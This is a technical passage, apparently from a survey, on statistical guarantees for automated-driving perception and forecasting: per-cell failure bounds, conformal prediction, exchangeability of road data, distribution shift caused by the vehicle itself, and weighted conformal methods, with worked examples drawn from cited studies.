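Suppose rainy nights on one type of road make up 2% of encounters. The model fails in 20% of these and in 0.3% of all others, so its overall failure rate is 0.69%. A random sample of 6,552 encounters would contain about 45 failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.88% on the overall rate with 95% confidence. The region passes despite the 20% failure rate on those rainy nights. Sorting the failures by cell would reveal the problem, since about 26 of the 45 come from the rainy-night cell, but certifying the region as a whole doesn't require this step.

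Like marginal coverage, the region's bound is a very weak guarantee for a small group. Here, the failure rate in the bad cell could be as high as 44% (0.88% divided by 2%) without violating the bound.

The bound for the region also depends on how often each cell occurs. If rainy nights rise to 10% of encounters in winter, the overall failure rate rises to 2.3% even if the model stays the same. Bounding each cell separately avoids this problem, because if every cell has a failure rate of at most 1%, so does any mixture of them.

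### How large should a cell be?

A cell's bound, like a region's, applies only to an average, so a large cell can meet its bound even if the system performs badly in part of it. Small cells reduce this risk, but they need more data in total, and each one takes longer to fill with enough data.

The search data can also show where to set a boundary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes, in a study of aircraft that land by camera, that the limits engineers set for a whole system don't always match those that matter for a learned model. If failures rise sharply below a certain brightness, that brightness is a better boundary than sunset.

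Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying regions of trusted predictions*, show what it takes to extend a cell's bound to every point inside it. They assume that the probability of a label is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between two points. Applied to failures, this says that similar conditions have similar failure rates. In a square cell with sides of length $r$, the failure rate at any point then exceeds the cell's average by at most $\lambda r \sqrt{2}$. (Their formula keeps $\sqrt{2}$ for any number of attributes, but with ordinary distance and $d$ attributes it should be $\sqrt{d}$.)

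For example, suppose brightness and rainfall are each scaled from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The developer wants 95% joint confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% at every point. The table combines the Lipschitz allowance with the binomial bound.

| Cells | Allowance for variation inside a cell | Failure-free cases per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 points | impossible | – |
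| 225 | 0.94 points | about 14,700 | 3.3 million |
| 400 | 0.71 points | about 3,060 | 1.2 million |
| 900 | 0.47 points | about 1,850 | 1.7 million |

With 100 cells, the allowance alone exceeds the limit. With 900, each cell needs fewer cases, but there are so many cells that the total is too high. Even the best number of cells requires more than a million cases, and $\lambda$ has to come from outside knowledge. For most developers, the realistic goal is to bound each cell's average.

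### Empty cells and wrongly recognised conditions

If a cell contains no test cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 100%, so the cell stays outside the region until the developer has collected enough cases there.

Merging a nearly empty cell with a neighbour does not fix the lack of data about that cell. If the developer combines three cases of snow at dusk with 543 cases of snow by day, the merged cell has enough data, but its bound reflects performance in snow by day almost exclusively.

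As with separate thresholds, the car must recognise which cell it is in, and weather is difficult because the car has to sense it. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could recognise 232 conditions and road features without being trained for the task. Each condition or feature had ten images chosen to show it clearly. The best model identified 73% of them. For the 12 weather conditions, the results ranged from 32% to 77%.

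Ünal and colleagues consider this too low for a sensor that determines on its own whether a car is inside its ODD, but high enough to be useful for checking routes offline. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. But most of the pictures show daytime scenes, and rain at night is probably harder to recognise.

Such mistakes can invalidate a certificate. Suppose heavy rain makes up 10% of encounters and lies outside the region. The detector fails in 0.5% of dry encounters and 20% of those in heavy rain. Human labels put each test case in the correct cell, so the dry cell can pass a 1% limit on the failure rate. But if the car classifies 27% of heavy-rain encounters as dry, the failure rate across all encounters it classifies as dry is 1.07%.

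The remedy is to define the cells by the output of the car's own weather recogniser and use those same cells in the test. The recogniser then becomes part of the frozen system, so replacing it means repeating the test.

### Learning from earlier drives through the same place

There are several ways to propose a region for such a test. In an early one, *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) used a record of how well perception had worked at each place to decide where a car should offer to drive itself and where a person should drive.

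At each location, the record counts $n$ observations of a pedestrian detector. A correct detection is a success, and a missed pedestrian or a false alarm is a failure. The detector's unknown success rate there is $\theta$. Before the first visit, every value of $\theta$ is equally likely. After $k$ successes, the probability distribution of $\theta$ is

$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k).$$

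This is a Beta-Bernoulli model, and updating it takes only two counters per place. The detector counts as failing if $\theta$ is at most a threshold $\tau$. Driving autonomously while it fails has a loss of $L_{\text{offer}}$, and refusing to drive while it works has a loss of $L_{\text{deny}}$. The car offers autonomy when that has the lower expected loss:

$$L_{\text{offer}}\, P(\theta \le \tau) < L_{\text{deny}}\, P(\theta > \tau).$$

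At a place with three successes and one failure, the probability that $\theta$ exceeds the threshold of 0.6 is 66%. If driving with a failing detector is as bad as refusing needlessly, the probability must exceed 50% for the car to offer to drive, so it offers. If driving with a failing detector is three times as bad, the probability must exceed 75%, so the car refuses. At a place the car has never visited, the probability is 40%, so it refuses in both cases.

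Gurău and colleagues tested two versions on 60 km of driving in Milton Keynes, England, over eight trips along the same route in six months. One version uses all earlier observations near the current position. The other uses only earlier images that resemble the current camera image, so at night it relies mainly on earlier night drives. Labelling 70,000 images by hand was impractical, so they treated the pedestrian positions from a laser-based detector as correct.

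The table shows results for two pedestrian detectors with equal losses and a threshold of 0.6. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Detector and record | Frames driven autonomously | Refused without an error | Driven despite an error | Errors among driven frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older detector, place only | 6.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% | 21% |
| Older detector, place and appearance | 41.3% | 27.7% | 12.4% | 30% |
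| Neural network, place only | 16.6% | 39.7% | 6.9% | 41% |
| Neural network, place and appearance | 32.7% | 30.7% | 14.1% | 43% |

The same figures imply that always driving autonomously would have produced errors in 43% of frames with the older detector and 51% with the neural network. Using the records therefore lowered the error rate, but the accepted frames were still far from reliable. These rates somewhat overstate the danger, because a frame counts as an error if it contains even one false alarm or a pedestrian whom the camera found and the laser missed.

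Gurău and colleagues report that their method leads to fewer wrong decisions than keeping autonomy always on or always off, but this depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, decisions based on the place-only record for the older detector were wrong in 53% of frames, compared with 43% when autonomy was always on.

The resulting region was also too fragmented to use. In one setting with the neural network, the decision changed every metre on average. Gurău and colleagues cite research finding that a driver may need 15 seconds to take over. A car at 50 km/h covers more than 200 metres in that time.

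The record has no finite-sample guarantee. Its probabilities are correct only if the prior is right, the observations at a place are independent and the success rate there stays the same. Consecutive frames of the study's misleading bicycle rack, for example, aren't independent. The weak results are due more to the low threshold and the few visits than to the Bayesian model. With a threshold of 0.99, the record would need 298 successes without a failure to reach 95% probability, one fewer than the binomial bound requires.

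To add a guarantee, the developer would freeze the map of accepted road segments and test it on new trips, counting each passage through a segment as one case. Certifying a failure rate below 1% on one segment takes 299 failure-free passages, or about five months at two a day, so the developer would have to group similar segments or use a fleet. This is simplest for the place-only record. With the version that also uses appearance, a dispatcher can't know in advance where the car will drive.

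### Turning a detector's errors into readable rules

The fuzzy-rule monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* defines a region in terms people can understand. It describes each image by attributes such as weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast. An algorithm groups similar images into clusters and starts a new cluster when an image resembles none of the existing ones. For each cluster, it learns a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss an object. The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a cluster to a greater or lesser degree.

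The algorithm learned ten clusters for a widely used detector, YOLOv5, from 6,127 road images in the BDD collection, and classified two of them as unreliable. The paper converts the other eight into an ODD in the ISO 34503 format. This ODD allows city streets and highways at any time of day, in clear, overcast, partly cloudy or snowy weather. Conditional rules exclude the two unreliable clusters, one of which represents dark images of city streets on clear nights.

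The exclusions are single values, such as a brightness of 18.167. Taken literally, they would exclude almost nothing, so a usable ODD would need ranges.

The eight retained clusters are also reliable only relative to the excluded ones. Clustering separates better conditions from worse ones, but it can't make the better ones good enough. The paper gives a misperception rate of 23% for the retained clusters, though its formulas don't make clear whether this includes every missed object or only those in the car's path. Its benchmark figures imply that about 41% of held-out images inside the new ODD contained a missed object and about 0.5% contained a miss that the paper counts as hazardous.

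The method adds a margin for sampling error, but this doesn't give a finite-sample guarantee. The margin relies on a large-sample normal approximation, uses the same images that were used to form the clusters, and doesn't correct for testing eight clusters.

To add a guarantee, the developer would assign every image to exactly one cluster, freeze the rules and test each retained cluster on new data. With eight clusters, limiting the failure rate to 1% in each takes 505 failure-free cases per cluster. If any missed object counts as a failure, this detector would have almost no chance of passing.

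### A map of the data is not a map of performance

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build an ODD from recorded conditions without relying on experts to draw its boundary. They treat each record as a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as speed and altitude. Around each point $x_i$ they place a kernel $\alpha_i$, a smooth bump that is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps combine into

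$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

and a condition $x$ lies inside the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ is at least a threshold $\zeta$. Isolated points get narrower bumps, so the region stays close to the data where records are sparse.

The method does come with a finite-sample guarantee. It sets $\zeta$ by split conformal prediction on held-out records, so that a new record of the same kind falls outside the region with a probability of at most, say, 10%. In selective prediction terms, this guarantees a minimum acceptance rate but does not bound selective risk.

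The region therefore marks where data exist, not where performance is good. If a fleet has recorded many rainy nights, the region includes rainy nights even if the fleet's detector often failed on them. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the method also leaves out valid conditions that nobody has recorded.

Their aviation test shows the second effect. They used 622,110 recorded states for a system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending and 385,925 for one that turns. The true ODD was known for both, and more than 99% of the test points the method accepted were inside it. But with a 10% limit on false exclusion, the method found only 59% of the valid test points for the first system and 46% for the second. The valid points it missed were mostly far from any recorded state.

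Developers can also give the method points that must stay outside the region, and it shrinks the nearby bumps until the region excludes them all. In a test with a forbidden zone, the method wrongly accepted 4.2% of the zone's held-out points without this step and 0.55% with it.

Estimating failure rates for groups of records in the search data is better than entering every detector failure as a forbidden point. With forbidden points, the region would lose a small area around every failure in a condition with a tolerable failure rate of 0.5%, but might lose nothing in a rarely recorded condition with a rate of 5%. After estimating the rates, the developer would freeze the region, divide it into cells and test them on fresh labelled cases to add the missing bound on failures.

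### When does a guarantee need prior knowledge?

Apart from its result on smoothness, the theory of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues offers guarantees for regions listed in advance. It concerns a binary classifier chosen from a class of classifiers because it makes the fewest errors on the training data. The procedure splits overlapping regions into separate pieces, divides the allowed chance of a false guarantee among them, and computes an upper bound on the error rate in each. If the bound for a piece is within the limit, the classifier answers. Otherwise the procedure returns both answers, which amounts to abstaining.

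One of their bounds has the form

$$\text{error rate in } B \;\le\; \frac{\text{share of labelled cases that are in } B \text{ and wrong} \;+\; \varepsilon}{\text{share of unlabelled cases in } B \;-\; \text{margin}}.$$

Here $B$ is the region, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for using the same labelled data to choose the classifier. This term is larger for more flexible classes of classifier, and the bound divides it by the region's share of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point and the region contains 10% of cases, the bound can't be below about 10%. For a neural network, $\varepsilon$ would normally be so large that the bound is useless. Testing the frozen network on separate data avoids this term.

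Their other bound relies on agreement between classifiers, and it applies when the developer knows that the class contains at least one very accurate classifier. If all the classifiers that do nearly as well as the best one on the training data give the same answers in a region, they agree there with the accurate one, so the chosen classifier must be accurate there too. Checking agreement takes no labels, which is useful to a company with millions of unlabelled images. But it requires comparing all the near-best classifiers in the class, and an ensemble of ten networks samples only a few of them.

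Both results are finite-sample, two-level guarantees that hold for all the listed regions at once. The paper has no experiments.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that any useful guarantee about an unknown label depends on prior knowledge of the task. This is convincing for a single point or a cell with too few cases. A cell with several hundred labelled cases needs much less prior knowledge, because the binomial bound works there without any assumption about how failures vary with the conditions, provided the cases are drawn independently from the situations the car will meet in that cell.

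## Why are road data not exchangeable with the calibration data?

The binomial bound requires calibration cases drawn independently from the conditions the car will meet. Conformal prediction requires only exchangeability, but road data are often not exchangeable with the calibration data.

Suppose a developer has nonconformity scores for 19 calibration scenes and adds the score of the next scene the car meets. The scenes are exchangeable if every order of the 20 scores is equally likely, so that nobody could tell from the values alone which score belongs to the new scene.

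The conformal proof uses exchangeability only once, to infer that the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20, and the rest of the proof is counting. If the new scene comes from harder conditions, high ranks become more likely and this inference fails. For example, if position errors are normally distributed around zero and a margin covers 90% of them, the same margin covers only 73% when the typical error grows by half.

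Exchangeable cases can depend on one another. For example, cards dealt from one pack are dependent because no card can appear twice, but they are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. Two-level guarantees usually require full independence.

### Frames from one drive

Because errors in consecutive frames tend to occur together, another frame from the same drive adds less information than a frame from a new drive. Suppose a developer has $n$ frames, with $m$ from each drive, and the errors in two frames of the same drive have a correlation of $\rho$. For estimating an error rate, the frames are worth about as much as

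$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table shows the result for 10,000 frames from 20 drives of equal length.

| Correlation within a drive | Equivalent independent frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1,670 |
| 0.1 | about 196 |
| 0.5 | about 40 |
| 1 | 20 |

In the last row, all frames of a drive have the same score, so a 90% target sets the threshold at the 19th smallest of 20 scores. Coverage then ranges from 78% to 98% across the middle 90% of calibration sets. With 10,000 independent frames, it would range from 89.5% to 90.5%.

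Splitting the frames at random hides the problem, because most test frames have near-duplicates in the calibration set. Coverage is close to the target, but the result applies only to further frames from the same 20 drives. Splitting by scene may not be enough either. *UniFusion* (2022), a paper on camera perception, notes that the standard training and validation sets of nuScenes contain many similar scenes, and proposes dividing the dataset by city and district.

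The remedy is to count each drive as one case. A developer can do this in several ways:

- **Draw one random frame from each drive.** The guarantee then covers a random frame of a new drive.
- **Use the largest score in each drive.** The guarantee covers every frame of a new drive at once, so the margins are wider.
- **Use the share of missed frames in each drive as the loss in conformal risk control.** This uses all the frames. With a 10% limit, the average share on the calibration drives must be at most 5.5% for 20 drives and 9.1% for 100.

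All three need at least 999 drives for a limit of 0.1%, however many frames each drive contains.

*Cocoon* (2024), which combines camera and laser data, draws one random frame from each of 100 nuScenes scenes. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has labels twice a second, so this reduces about 4,000 labelled frames to 100 cases. Only 12 were recorded at night. A separate night threshold for a 10% miss rate would have to be the largest of those 12 scores, and no finite threshold could guarantee a 5% miss rate. The method also assumes that the scenes are distinct enough to be exchangeable, which is doubtful if many show the same streets.

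### Roads that differ from the logs

Even whole drives are exchangeable only if the next drive is made under the same conditions as the recorded ones. A new city can change both the mix of situations and what tends to follow each one.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) shows that the mix of road situations can differ between cities. In about 120 hours of nuPlan driving from each of Boston and Singapore, each combination of situations in the paper's searches occurs on average fewer than 1,000 times in Boston and more than 2,000 times in Singapore. A threshold calibrated in Boston therefore gives too little weight to situations that are common in Singapore.

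The relation between the input and the true outcome can change too. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) uses the same two cities to test forecasters on unfamiliar roads, because Boston has a grid of streets and right-hand traffic, while Singapore has curved junctions and left-hand traffic. Suppose a forecaster's only input is that a car is slowing down with its left indicator on. In Boston, that car often has to wait for oncoming traffic before turning, but in Singapore it can usually turn at once.

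Seasons and road works also change road data within one city. Snow hides lane markings, and a construction site makes drivers follow cones instead of the lanes on the map. A calibration set collected in spring contains neither the snow nor the sites that open in autumn.

The logs also depend on where the fleet was allowed to drive. If a company keeps its cars off the road in heavy rain, its logs contain no heavy rain, so calibration on those logs won't cover heavy rain if the company later allows driving in it. Excluding a condition also stops the company from collecting data that could show the condition has become safe. For example, a company that keeps its driverless cars off freeways can't record how they handle construction sites there. Cars with human drivers can still collect images on such roads, but other drivers may behave differently around them than around driverless cars.

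### What tests on driving data have measured

Ries and colleagues acknowledge that changes in weather, lighting or sensors may violate exchangeability, but did not measure the effect. Few studies seem to have used recorded drives to measure conformal coverage directly across cities or weather conditions, and most tests measure something related instead.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that a detector recognised fewer objects in fog than in clear weather and fewer still in rain, and that its results were least stable at night. A conformal margin around the remaining boxes would not reveal the missed objects.

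*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests whether the uncertainty estimates of three-dimensional object detectors stay accurate when the sensor data deteriorate. Under simulated disturbances, standard corrections calibrated in good conditions performed little better than no correction. The study also calibrated on scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore. Its own method, which adjusts the uncertainty according to how familiar an object's features are, remained robust for box geometry, which differs little between the two cities. A change of city therefore may not harm every output equally.

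In Patel and Jung's test of laser detections, some thresholds failed in rain and on another dataset, but only if every frame was treated as independent.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* calibrated an image classifier on 1,000 clear ImageNet photographs and measured its coverage on others with added noise, motion blur or fog, each at five levels of severity. Average coverage over 200 repetitions was below the 90% target and fell further as severity rose. The test captures only part of what a vehicle would face, because real fog also changes how people drive.

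### When the software changes

Updating the network can break exchangeability even if the roads stay the same. The calibration scores are the old network's errors, and the new network makes different ones. If its errors are larger at night, the old margins are too narrow then, even if its average accuracy has improved.

When a network update breaks exchangeability, the repair is easier than for any other break, because the labels don't depend on the network. The developer can run the new network on the stored calibration images and compute new scores, as long as nobody has used those images to train it or to choose among candidate updates. For a forecaster, the developer must rerun the perception software too, because it produces the tracks that the forecaster takes as input. If the company changes the camera, however, the stored images no longer represent the images the new camera will record.

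Replaying old logs can't restore exchangeability after the planner changes, because the logs contain only people's responses to the old planner. If the new planner approaches a crossing faster, a pedestrian who stepped out in the recording might have waited.

### Road users who react to the vehicle

A conformal planner can itself make road data differ from its calibration data. Suppose a developer records pedestrians around a car that keeps no extra distance, and uses the forecasting errors to set the radius of the tubes. The car then keeps further away and people respond to the extra room, so the recorded errors no longer match those on the road. Recalibrating on new recordings changes the radius, which changes the car's behaviour again.

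Binny and Dixit, in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. Let $D_r$ be the distribution of everyone's paths in round $r$, $CP(D_r)$ the threshold that conformal prediction computes from it, and $F(q)$ the distribution of paths that results when the vehicle keeps a margin of $q$. Each round of recalibration then gives

$$D_{r+1} = F(CP(D_r)).$$

The developer wants a fixed point, which is a distribution that this loop leaves unchanged. At that point, the calibration data match the behaviour that the calibrated vehicle encounters.

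The loop converges to a single fixed point if neither step overreacts too much. To measure this, Binny and Dixit use the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of paths, which is the average distance by which one would have to move the paths to turn one distribution into the other. They assume that the threshold changes by at most $L_{CP}$ times this distance, and that the distribution of paths changes by at most $L_{MPC}$ times the change in the threshold. The condition for convergence is

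$$L_{MPC} \times L_{CP} < 1.$$

If the product is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the fixed point, so a distance of 2 metres shrinks to at most 12.5 centimetres after four rounds.

Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{CP}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but this bound can fail when people either wait or go. Suppose the error is 0.5 metres on 90.5% of paths and 5 metres on the other 9.5%, because the pedestrian steps out. The 90% threshold is then 0.5 metres. If one more pedestrian in a hundred steps out, the threshold jumps to 5 metres, although the average error rises by only 4.5 centimetres. The condition on the planner can fail similarly, for example when a slightly wider tube makes the car wait for a pedestrian instead of passing first.

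### Recalibrating in rounds

Binny and Dixit tested their method by simulating vehicles that start on a circle and cross it while avoiding one another. Each vehicle predicts the others' positions up to one second ahead. Only one vehicle uses conformal margins in the two-vehicle simulation, where the tolerated miss rate is 15%, while all three use them in the three-vehicle simulation, where the rate is 10%.

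The baseline calibrates once, on 1,000 runs. The iterative method splits the same number into four rounds of 250 and records each round using the margins from the previous one. To avoid overshooting, it moves the threshold only 80% or 90% of the way to its new value, and it stops when the threshold barely changes. A variant also retrains the forecaster in each round. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds with no collisions.

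| Vehicles and method | Miss rate | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margins | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two, calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, in rounds | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, in rounds with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, no margins | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three, calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, in rounds | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
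| Three, in rounds with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, calibrating only once made the margins so wide that some runs ended in deadlock. With three, the margins failed four times as often as they should have. A developer can't assume that a data shift caused by the vehicle's own behavior will only make the vehicle too cautious.

Recalibrating in rounds brought the miss rate close to the limit or below it. But with three vehicles and no retraining, the margins began to change again when the rounds continued past the stopping point. Binny and Dixit interpret this as a sign of an unstable fixed point. Their convergence condition implies a stable one, so the condition probably did not hold in this case.

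The guarantee also applies only once the loop has settled. With three vehicles and retraining, the first set of margins missed 71% of the time, and 5.8% of runs had a collision. A company would have to complete these rounds in simulation, so the result would depend on how realistically the simulated people react.

### A guarantee in every round

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for safety in every round. They start with a radius $r$ wide enough to be safe and collect runs with it. If these runs give a smaller threshold $q$, the next radius is $q$ plus an allowance for how much pedestrians might change their paths in response to the new plan. Let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on that change, in metres per metre of change in the radius. For $\kappa$ below 1, the smallest radius that satisfies this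 limit is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa}.$$

With a current radius of 2 metres, a threshold of 0.8 metres and $\kappa = 0.3$, the new radius is 1.08 metres. The method has a two-level guarantee in each round, and its convergence proof requires $\kappa < 1/3$.

In a simulation, a pedestrian moves away from a car, and the forecaster ignores the car. With 1,000 runs per round, the method kept coverage at its 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. Recalibrating without the allowance reduced coverage to nearly zero in the early rounds. Calibrating only once also reduced it to nearly zero. However, because the pedestrian moves away from the car, leaving the tube doesn't necessarily bring the two closer.

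The guarantee depends on knowing how strongly people can react to the car. It assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes only a small change in the pedestrian's path, so it does not cover someone who suddenly decides to cross. The car also follows one fixed plan in each run instead of replanning.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends this approach to teams of robots that all adjust their margins. Robots of the same type share a margin, and each mission contributes one score per type, however many robots take part. This score can exclude a set number of the worst robots. The sample size is the number of missions, for the same reason that a developer should count drives instead of frames.

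The guarantee holds after every update, with a stated confidence over the calibration missions. It assumes that missions are independent, that the initial margins are safe, and that the developer knows an upper limit on how much new margins can raise the scores. If no new margins satisfy the constraints, the developer returns to the initial ones.

In one simulation, six drones of two types carried a load together. After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.9% for one type and 96.1% for the other, against a target of 90%. In another, ground robots and drones moved in formation around obstacles, with 300 missions per round. Coverage stayed above 90% with the full method but fell below it without the allowance for shift.

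Cherenson and Panagou derive the limit on reactions for the load-carrying task from the drones' equations of motion. A robotaxi company might be able to derive a similar limit for encounters between its own cars, but it has no equations of motion for pedestrians and human drivers.

### Noticing that exchangeability has failed

A conformal test martingale monitors exchangeability as new cases arrive. It ranks each new score among all scores so far, breaking ties at random, and converts the rank into a number $p$ between 0 and 1. A low $p$ means an unusually large error. If the cases are exchangeable, every value of $p$ is equally likely, whatever came before.

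The monitor bets against this. It starts with a capital of 1, doubles it whenever $p$ is at most 0.1, and otherwise multiplies it by 8/9. Under exchangeability this is a fair game, because the average factor is

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1.$$

The chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however often the developer checks. An alarm at 100 therefore needs no correction for repeated testing.

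Suppose large errors become more common, so that 25% of new cases have a $p$ of at most 0.1. At its average growth rate, the capital reaches 100 after about 54 cases. If the share rises only to 15%, reaching 100 takes about 1,200 cases, or under 400 with a more cautious bet. The monitor should receive one score per drive, because a run of similar frames would trigger it even if the roads had not changed. A fleet can collect 54 drives in a day, but the alarm comes too late for the first cars that meet the new conditions.

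Road data may not be exchangeable with the calibration data even if a monitor raises no alarm. The monitor may miss a rise in errors on rainy nights when those drives are pooled with thousands of ordinary ones. It can also miss a slow change, because the changed cases become part of the record against which it ranks new ones.

Computing the scores also requires ground-truth labels, which for a detector people usually have to add by hand. A developer may therefore prefer to monitor quantities that need no labels, such as image brightness or the network's internal features. This can reveal a new camera fault or a new city within hours, although some of the changes it detects will be harmless.

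Monitoring a forecaster's inputs can't reveal a change in the outcomes that follow them. Suppose pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop, and the share who step out in front of one rises from 5% to 15%. Until they step out, they stand at the kerb exactly as before, so the inputs have the same distribution and no test on them can detect the change, however many images it uses. The forecasting errors can reveal it without human labels, because a few seconds later the car's sensors record who stepped out.

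## Which guarantees survive distribution shift?

A guarantee can survive distribution shift if some part of the problem stays the same or if the shift has a known limit. Guarantees differ in what must stay the same and in what information the developer must supply. Below, $P$ is the distribution of the calibration cases and $Q$ is the distribution of the cases the car encounters in use.

### A new mix of the same conditions

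The simplest guarantee needs no new method. Suppose a developer has certified an upper bound $b_c$ on the failure rate $r_c$ in each cell $c$ of the declared region, and a share $w_c$ of all cases falls into that cell. The overall failure rate is then

$$\sum_c w_c r_c \;\le\; \sum_c w_c b_c \;\le\; \max_c b_c,$$

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The developer doesn't need to know the shares, so the bound holds in a dry summer and in a wet winter, provided the failure rate within each cell stays the same.

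If the failure rate is at most 0.2% on dry days, 0.5% on wet days and 1% at night, it is at most 1% in any mix of these conditions. An operator who controls part of the mix can guarantee a lower rate. For example, keeping nights to at most 30% of encounters lowers the bound to 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.5%, or 0.65%. Similarly, a method with at least 90% coverage in every group has at least 90% coverage in any mix of those groups.

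The assumption fails when the mix of cases within a cell changes. Suppose the detector fails in 10% of dusk encounters with a low sun ahead and in 0.5% of other dusk encounters. If low sun makes up 5% of the dusk cell during the test, the cell's failure rate is 0.98%, which is below a 1% limit. If that share rises to 20% in autumn, the failure rate becomes 2.4%, although every case still belongs to the dusk cell. The developer would have to make low sun a separate cell.

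How stable the rates are depends on the model as well as the roads. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* used nuScenes recordings to compare a simple forecaster's errors in Boston and Singapore. The 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 metres in the other. The forecaster only extends each vehicle's current motion, so its errors depend on how vehicles move and hardly at all on the city. A forecaster that had learned Boston's streets might well have done worse in Singapore.

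This guarantee suits a region declared in advance, since such a region is already a list of cells.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, can adjust for gradual changes in the inputs. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same.

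The method relies on the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, which is how many times as common an input is in use as in the calibration data. For any quantity $h$ that depends on the input and the outcome,

$$E_Q[h(X,Y)] = E_P[w(X)\,h(X,Y)].$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* by writing the left side of the equation as an average over inputs and replacing $q(x)$ with $w(x)\,p(x)$. Nothing else changes, because the outcomes for a given input have the same probabilities under both distributions. If $h$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the equation gives the miss rate in the new conditions from cases recorded in the old ones.

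To turn this into a threshold, the method gives each calibration case and the new case $x$ a share of the total weight:

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The threshold is the smallest score such that calibration cases scoring at or below it hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. If all weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The new case's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. When $p_{\text{new}}$ exceeds $\alpha$, the calibration cases can't reach the required share, and the prediction set contains every possible answer, which for a vehicle amounts to abstaining.

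Suppose 2 of 1,000 calibration pedestrians appear on rainy nights, and the tolerated miss rate is 10%. In a new city, rainy nights account for 20% of pedestrians, so each rainy-night pedestrian gets a weight of 100. A new one has 100/1,100 of the total weight, or 9.1%, which is below 10%, so the threshold is still finite. But the threshold must cover both rainy-night calibration cases, so the margin must be at least as large as the worse one requires. If the share of rainy nights rises to 30%, the new case has 13% of the weight, which exceeds the tolerated 10%, and the prediction set becomes unbounded.

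With 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% target, the method abstains on inputs more than about 111 times as common in use as in the calibration data. With a 0.1% target, it abstains on almost any input that is more common in use.

The effective sample size, $(\sum_j w_j)^2 / \sum_j w_j^2$, is a useful diagnostic. It is about 48 in the example with 20% rainy nights, so the 1,000 cases carry roughly as much information about the new city as 48 cases recorded there.

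### How often weighted conformal prediction abstains

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested the method on real shifts in engineering data rather than driving data. They compared 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven datasets. Five of the hardest tests required extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data.

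In the hard tests, the 11 methods that always return an interval covered the true value in only 40% to 75% of cases, averaged over the datasets. Weighted conformal prediction covered about 95% of the cases it answered, but it abstained on 85% of all cases and on 98% of those in the extrapolation tests. On the concrete dataset, it covered only 67% of the few cases it answered.

Better estimates of the density ratio would not have helped much. Where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact ratio, the method abstained just as often, because too few calibration cases resembled the new ones and reweighting cannot add information about conditions missing from the data.

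In the other two datasets, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, which violates the covariate-shift assumption. In one, a turbofan engine develops a kind of fault that is missing from the training data, and in the other, an air-quality sensor enters its first winter. The new inputs overlap widely with the old ones, so the weights stay moderate and give no signal to abstain. If the published averages give each dataset equal weight, the method still answered about half of these cases, without a valid guarantee. A forecaster trained in right-hand traffic would face the same problem in left-hand traffic.

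The density ratio is also hard to estimate for images or whole paths. Wang and colleagues estimate it from a path's distances to its $k$-th nearest neighbours in the training data and in the deployment data. They raise the ratio of these distances to the power of the number of features, so with ten features, doubling the ratio multiplies the estimate by 1,024. They therefore limit the weights to a fixed range to keep a few cases from dominating. But if the same limit applies to the new case's weight, the method may give a finite answer where it should abstain.

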